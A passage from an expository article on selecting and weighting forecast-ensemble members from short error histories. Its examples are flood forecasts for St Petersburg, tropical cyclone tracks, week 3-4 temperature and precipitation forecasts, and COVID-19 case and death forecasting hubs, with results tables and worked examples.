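| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |

Varying the settings added many poor networks, which made the simple average worse, but it also added better ones for the adaptive methods to find. Weights based on a rolling window barely improved on the simple average. With 1,000 members, making weights inversely proportional to past error leaves most of the total weight on mediocre members, whereas Hedge's exponential weights can nearly exclude them.

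Follow-the-Leader and AdaHedge both use the entire record, not just the last two quarters. Using all of it suits a pool whose members' quality is stable. The researchers trained each network once and then left it unchanged, so a network with poor settings stayed poor. But economists revise their methods and respond to one another, so their old errors may be a poor guide to how they forecast now.

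Putting all the weight on a single leader was also riskier than spreading it. Follow-the-Leader did worse than the simple average in two of the 16 pools, once by a wide margin (0.907 against 0.741), whereas AdaHedge beat the simple average in all 16.

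## Picking members from short error histories in flood, weather and epidemic forecasting

Error records grow much faster in flood, weather and epidemic forecasting than in the European survey, where economists forecast four times a year. The flood models for St Petersburg, for example, forecast four times a day. But these records also go out of date faster. A storm passes within days and an epidemic wave within months, and a model that predicted the last one well may predict the next one badly. Forecasters in these fields have therefore tried choosing members using very little history, sometimes a single observation.

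### How the St Petersburg method chooses

For the flood forecasts, Kovalchuk and colleagues predicted the error of each possible combination and used the one with the lowest prediction. The method works as follows:

1. For every subset of the models, fit a weighted combination to past observations by least squares.
2. For every combination, fit a second regression that predicts its error from two points of the observed history, counted from the start of the forecast.
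3. When new forecasts arrive, enter the latest observations into these second regressions.
4. Issue the combination with the lowest predicted error.

With 13 models, step 1 involves 61,440 weights and intercepts, and step 2 another 24,576 coefficients. A computer can fit them quickly, but it has to estimate them all from the same limited record of storms.

The paper does not specify what the two points contain. If they are water levels, they show how high the water is and how fast it is rising, and the method picks the combination that has usually been accurate in that situation. If they are the combination's own errors, the method picks whichever combination is currently accurate.

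The team measured error by warping distance, which largely ignores shifts in timing. On average, the chosen combination's error was about 8.9% lower than the error from combining all the models, but on some dates the choice made the forecast worse. The text does not give the number of forecasts averaged, or how often and by how much the choice made them worse. It also mentions no test period separate from the data used to fit the regressions. If there was none, selection bias accounts for part of the 8.9%.

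It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using fewer members and how much from changing them. The paper compares the method with the regression on all the models, but not with a fixed smaller subset or a simple average.

Another of the team's experiments combined two models using 13 formulas, some of which took the higher of the two forecasts. A Markov chain picked the formula for the next forecast by estimating how often each formula is best after another one was best. The mean absolute error was 7.47 cm, 9.4% lower than the 8.25 cm from an ordinary regression on both models. This approach depends directly on persistence and requires knowing which formula was best last time. The paper does not describe how the test allowed for forecasts whose outcomes were still incomplete.

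### Switching only for a large predicted gain

A forecaster who always picks the combination with the lowest predicted error may switch every six hours. Kovalchuk and colleagues tried a rule that keeps the current combination unless another's predicted quality is better by at least some threshold. Every threshold from 0.04 to 0.96 did better than switching freely.

A threshold for switching subsets can reduce wrong switches. Suppose the current subset is 1 cm more accurate than a rival, but the predicted difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A forecaster who switches for any predicted gain will wrongly switch 37% of the time. Requiring a predicted gain of at least 3 cm reduces this to 9%.

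The right threshold depends on the number of rivals. With 20 such rivals and independent random errors, at least one will pass the 3 cm threshold 85% of the time. A threshold of 8 cm would reduce that to about 3%, but a rival that really was 5 cm better would pass only 16% of the time. Overlap between subsets makes the problem less severe than this, but choosing among 8,192 candidates still requires more caution than choosing between two.

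The paper does not give the unit of its threshold. If 0.96 means the predicted error has to fall by 96%, the forecaster would hardly ever switch. In that case, sticking with almost any starting choice did better than switching freely, which would suggest that many of the switches responded to noise. The wide range does mean that a forecaster would not have needed to find exactly the right threshold in advance.

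### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

The errors of a St Petersburg forecast that reaches 192 hours ahead aren't fully known until eight days after its release, so the latest forecast with complete errors may have begun before the cyclone now threatening the city existed.

The alternative is to judge recent forecasts on the hours that have already passed. A 60-hour forecast from yesterday has 24 hours of known errors, and today's forecast can at least be compared with the current water level. These errors are recent, but they may be a poor guide to accuracy later in the forecast. Some versions of the St Petersburg models are adjusted to observations before the forecast starts. Such a version is likely to have small errors in its first few hours even if it is no more accurate than the others two days later.

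Revisions to the observations cause a related problem, especially in epidemics. In February 2021, Ohio's reported COVID-19 deaths included a large spike, and a week later the authorities had redistributed those deaths over earlier weeks. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, warn that model rankings can change dramatically depending on whether a forecaster uses the original or the revised figures. A test that chooses members using revised data can therefore give the ensemble a substantial advantage that forecasters could not have had at the time.

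### Cyclone tracks: judging members by the first 12 hours

The ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reaches forecasters in China about 12 hours after the model run starts. By then they know where a tropical cyclone has gone, so they can compare the first 12 hours of each member's track with the cyclone's observed path before using the rest.

Qi, Yu and Chen (2014), in *Selective ensemble‐mean technique for tropical cyclone track forecast*, proposed keeping every member whose 12-hour position error is below the ensemble's average, then combining those members with equal weights or with weights that depend on that error. Dong and Zhang (2016), in *OBEST*, changed the rule to keep a fixed number of members. They chose 20 of the 51 members because keeping between 16 and 21 gave the lowest errors at most lead times for cyclones in the western North Pacific in 2010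 and 2011.

The China Meteorological Administration then used the method in its daily work in 2012 and 2013. This was a stronger test than most, because the number of members was based on data from earlier years and the forecasters chose the members in real time. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions of 56 cyclones.

| Hours after the start of the model run | All 51 members | Best 20 at 12 hours | Reduction |
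|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 73 km | 61 km | 15.3% |
| 48 | 124 km | 117 km | 5.5% |
| 72 | 193 km | 189 km | 2.0% |
| 96 | 288 km | 277 km | 3.5% |

The gain was smaller than in the development years, when it was 18.5% at 24 hours and 10.1% at 48 hours. The differences were statistically significant only at the shorter lead times. The 24-hour result is also less impressive than it looks, because half of the 24 hours had already passed when the forecast arrived.

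The average error of the agency's official 24-hour forecasts fell from 120 km in 2011 to 85 km in 2013. Dong and Zhang suggest that the new method may have contributed, but it can hardly have been the main cause, because choosing members lowered the 24-hour error by only about 12 km compared with averaging all of them.

Early errors are informative here because they come from the same forecast. Suppose six members place a cyclone 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km too far east after 12 hours. Their average is 35 km off, and the average of the best three is 20 km off. If every error doubles by the next day, the average of the best three is 40 km off and that of the full ensemble is 70 km off. But if the members' later errors are unrelated to their early ones, the best three are expected to be no closer than the other three, and their average is noisier than the full ensemble's because it has fewer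 members. If early and late errors have a correlation of r, members that start one standard deviation better than average are expected to be only r standard deviations better later.

That correlation falls with time. Dong and Zhang explain that small errors eventually alter the large-scale winds that steer the cyclone, after which an accurate early position makes little difference. When they repeated the selection using cyclone positions revised after the season, it improved 77.6% of the 24-hour forecasts, about 60% of those for 48 and 72 hours, and just over half of those for 96 and 120 hours.

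A longer error record would not help in choosing members of this ensemble. They come from one model run with slightly different starting conditions, and the most accurate member changes from run to run, so member 17's errors yesterday don't indicate how accurate member 17 will be today. The 13 St Petersburg models, by contrast, stay the same from one forecast to the next, so a model's errors last month may indicate how accurate it will be next month.

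Cyclone forecasters can also choose among separate models. *Selective Ensemble Mean Technique for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts Using Multi-Model Ensembles* (2015) tested this with single forecasts from 11 weather centres for 91 cyclones between 2010 and 2013. Leaving out the models with large early errors reduced the error of the simple average by 14.4% at 24 hours, 7.4% at 48 hours and 4.7% at 72 hours, but using the European Centre's model every time was more accurate still. According to the study, this was partly because early and late errors were only weakly correlated. When one member has been much better than the rest over several years, its long record is more useful for choosing members than a single early error.

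### More members to choose from

Dong and Zhang also added 21 members from the American weather service to the European Centre's 51. The average of all 72 was about as accurate as the average of the original 51. But choosing the best 28 of the 72 reduced the error by 5% to 10% compared with choosing 20 of the 51, and the advantage lasted up to 120 hours.

The American members thus made little difference until the forecasters had a way to choose among them. One likely reason is that members of one ensemble share their model's mistakes, so even the best of them may be on the wrong side of the true track. In July 2013, for example, most of the European members predicted that Tropical Storm Cimaron would move towards Vietnam, while most of the American ones predicted that it would turn north. The storm went to the south-eastern coast of China, and the members chosen from the combined pool predicted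 the turn. Dong and Zhang picked this storm to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

The results for the larger pool have two limitations. First, the team chose members using cyclone positions that the Japan Meteorological Agency had revised after the season, which forecasters would not have had. The choice of positions matters because two agencies' estimates for the same cyclone differed by 23 km on average. Second, the American system moves each simulated cyclone to its observed position before the run begins. Dong and Zhang list this as a possible drawback for their method because it affects the early errors it uses to tell members apart.

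### Choosing members by how well they agree with another forecast

Early errors help little in choosing members for forecasts three or four weeks ahead. Baggett, Halpert and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Subsampling to Improve Week 3-4 Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts*, worked with the more than 200 members that the US Climate Prediction Center has from several models for this range. Instead of using early errors, they compared each member's forecast for week 2 with a separate blend of newer forecasts for that week. The blend gives half the weight to the European Centre's ensemble and a quarter each to an American and a Canadian ensemble. They dropped the third of the members that differed most from the blend and averaged the remaining members' forecasts for weeks 3 and 4.

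This method needs no outcomes, so it has no verification delay. It assumes that the blend is a good substitute for later observations, and that members that are accurate in week 2 will tend to stay accurate.

The team tested the method on 156 weekly forecasts for the United States. The table gives the Heidke skill score, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| August to July | Temperature, all members | Temperature, chosen members | Precipitation, all members | Precipitation, chosen members |
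|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 2018–2019 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| 2019–2020 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Choosing members helped in five of the six cases and improved forecasts of the large-scale air flow in all three years. But the differences are small. The largest percentage gain, about 20% for precipitation in 2017–2018, was only 1.2 points, from a very low score. Consecutive forecasts cover overlapping fortnights, so each year provides fewer than 52 independent tests.

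In 2018–2019, choosing members lowered the precipitation score from 13.6 to 13.1, a loss of 3.7%. The dropped members still scored worse on their own, at 9.6. Including them nevertheless improved the average, much as the removal rule for simple averages would allow if their errors partly offset those of the other members.

Baggett and colleagues also report that the skill score would quickly double if forecasters could remove members in order of their actual errors in weeks 3 and 4. The real method raised the average temperature score over the three years from 18.1 to 19.6. The team suspects that it works because the pool mixes different models and starting dates, while the blend is very good and partly independent. If so, some of the benefit comes from applying newer information to older forecasts. The same method might do little for a pool of forecasts that all started on the same day.

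Other methods use agreement within the pool. *Weighted Position and Motion Vector Consensus of Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction* gives more weight to models whose 60- to 72-hour forecasts are close to the 11-model average, then applies those weights to the 96- to 120-hour forecasts. For 24 storms in 2006, the weighted average had consistently smaller errors than the unweighted one. Kovalchuk and colleagues likewise suggest detecting a failing flood model by its distance from the others. But a model can also differ from the others because it is the only one that is right. Ray and colleagues decided against automatically removing outlying epidemic forecasts partly because sometimes only one or two models captured a period of exponential growth.

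A forecaster may also have physical grounds for distrusting a model. Sampson, Knaff and Fukada (2007), in *Operational Evaluation of a Selective Consensus in the Western North Pacific Basin*, describe a system used at the Joint Typhoon Warning Center to detect known types of weather-model error. Forecasters drop any model they suspect will be more than about 555 km off after 72 hours, and average the rest.

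### The best COVID-19 models of the last four weeks

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from independent teams. Becker and colleagues used them to test whether picking the best recent models would have improved the combined forecast. They covered cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 dates from March 2021 to March 2022. On each date they ranked the models by their weighted interval scores over the previous four weeks, separately for cases and deaths in each country. They then combined the best 3, 5, 8 or 10.

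They left out the most recent two-week-ahead forecast because nobody would have known its outcome yet. That leaves at most seven scores per model for each choice, four for forecasts one week ahead and three for forecasts two weeks ahead. These scores also overlap, since two can refer to the same week.

The chosen models did about as well as the median of all eligible models. When Becker and colleagues averaged over the five countries, the relative error was usually close to 1, whether they combined the chosen models by mean or median and whether or not they gave better models more weight. In individual countries, the same method sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Forecasts of deaths more often became worse, and they had the largest increases in error. The clearest exception was forecasts of cases in Poland, which improved, but the team found nothing distinctive about the models involved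 and think the improvement may be chance. Choosing models did somewhat worse in countries with fewer models.

In the other half of the study, the researchers combined models in every possible way and scored all the combinations that had enough data. For most countries, the typical combination improved most as it grew from two models to four. Beyond that, accuracy improved slowly or not at all, except in forecasts of deaths in Poland. Scores also varied less between combinations as they grew, even at sizes where some combinations had no model in common.

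Some small combinations beat the full ensemble over the whole year, but the previous month's scores did not indicate which ones. For some countries and targets, hardly any smaller combination did better than the full ensemble.

Combining different types of model, such as statistical models and models of disease transmission, did no better overall than combining models of a single type. Becker and colleagues advise organizers to collect around four to six models and take the unweighted median. They add that their pools contained no near-copies and no models that were poor throughout the year, the two cases where theory gives the best reasons to drop members.

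Using the median probably matters too. One wildly high forecast among ten can make a simple average much too high but hardly moves the median, so a forecaster who uses the median has less to gain from removing that model.

### American deaths and cases

Ray and colleagues reported that choosing models by recent performance worked well on American data. Each week, they took the ten models with the best weighted interval scores over the past 12 weeks. They gave better models more weight using an exponential formula like Hedge's, and each week they used past results to set how strongly the formula favored better models. They developed the method on forecasts up to April 2021, then tested it unchanged on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022.

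Choosing and weighting models improved forecasts of both cases and deaths in the development period. In the test period, it still improved death forecasts, but its case forecasts were worse than the plain median of all models. Its death forecasts beat the plain median in nearly every week, and the American hub adopted the method for its official death forecasts in November 2021.

According to the team, a few models stayed good at forecasting deaths for a long time because deaths follow cases. A model that uses recent case numbers can often predict when deaths are about to rise or fall, in one wave after another. Nothing comparable gives early warning of cases. Many of the best recent models for cases were simply extending the current trend, which fails when the trend changes.

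A made-up outbreak shows what happens then. Weekly cases are 100, 200, 400, 800, 600 and 400. One model forecasts that cases will change by the same factor as last week, and the other forecasts no change. The last column shows the error of a forecaster who always uses whichever model had the smaller error the week before.

| Week | Cases | Error of the growth model | Error of the no-change model | Error after choosing |
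|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 0 | 200 | – |
| 4 | 800 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 600 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 400 | 50 | 200 | 200 |

Over the last three weeks, the forecaster's average error is 400, compared with 308 for the simple average of the two models and 350 for the worse model alone. The forecaster relies on the growth model as the peak arrives and drops it when the decline becomes predictable.

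Something very similar happened in the summer of 2021. Karlen-pypm was the only model in the American hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave in July, and it had by far the best scores then. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. The weighted ensemble gave the model more weight just as its performance dropped. The same thing happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

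Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight. These were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even knowing one week's best weights exactly would have been a poor guide to the next week's.

Capping any single model at 20% or 30% of the total weight greatly improved the forecasts of cases, mainly near the peaks. For deaths, caps of 30% or higher made little difference. A 10% cap, which gives the ten chosen models equal weights, did not help with either. The team tested the caps after seeing the data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the hub adopted the 30% cap in January 2022.

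In Europe, the method was worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suspect that missing forecasts were the cause. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so only two or three of the ten best models overall might have forecasts for a particular country. They suggested that estimating weights separately by location might help. Becker and colleagues chose models separately for each country and still found no consistent gain, so missing forecasts are probably not the whole explanation.

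The American choices were also based on more data. Twelve weeks of forecasts for 50 states at four horizons give each model roughly 2,000 scores. Even though errors in neighbouring states are related, these scores are much more informative than the seven available for a single European country. But choosing failed for the American forecasts of cases, which had just as many scores, because the good models did not stay good.

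### Choosing by the state of the epidemic

If some models do well while cases rise and others while they fall, a forecaster could choose models by the current state of the epidemic instead of last month's scores. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested this on 324 simulated outbreaks. The outbreaks differed in how quickly people became ill, how severely, and how much they moved. Fourteen models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead.

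The team divided each outbreak into five states, from minimal to very high transmission, according to how many others each infected person was infecting. On about half of the outbreaks, they found the five models with the best average rank in each state. On the other half, they combined those five, weighting each in inverse proportion to its average rank.

The models' relative performance depended on the level of transmission. One statistical model was among the best when transmission was high but did worse than six others when it was low. Choosing models by transmission level gave the best overall rank on the weighted interval score, ahead of every single model and five other ways of combining them. The median of all 14 models came close overall and did better when transmission was high.

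The researchers then applied the same choices to real COVID-19 data from 2020 for Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States. In the table, a rank of 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst. The percentage errors leave out each method's worst 5% of forecasts.

| Measure | Median of all 14 | Five chosen by state | Simple average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on interval score, 7 days | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
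| Rank on interval score, 14 days | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Mean percentage error, 7 days | 14% | 15% | 22% |
| Mean percentage error, 14 days | 27% | 56% | 145% |

Choosing by state did much better than the simple average but not as well as the median. At 14 days, its percentage error was higher than the 38% of a naive forecast that repeats the average of the past week. Whether choosing appears to work therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. The cyclone and Climate Prediction Center studies compared their choices with an average of all members, while the COVID-19 studies compared theirs with a median, which is harder to beat when a few members sometimes fail badly.

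The simulated outbreaks also gave the method an advantage that it lost on real data. One simulator produced them all, so a model that did well in a given state in one outbreak was likely to do well there in the next. The method needed roughly 50 outbreaks for training, about 15% of the total, and did much worse with fewer. No health agency has records of 50 outbreaks of a new disease, so the team proposes using simulated ones. How useful these are depends on how closely they resemble the real epidemic.

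River forecasters have more past cases to draw on than forecasters of an epidemic in its first year, because a gauge with decades of daily readings can supply many days that resemble today. Thébault, Knoben and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Combination of a Multi-Model Ensemble for Improved Streamflow Simulations*, weight river models by how well they did under similar past conditions, however long ago. This improved on fixed combinations in simulations of past flows, but the team has yet to apply it to real-time forecasts.
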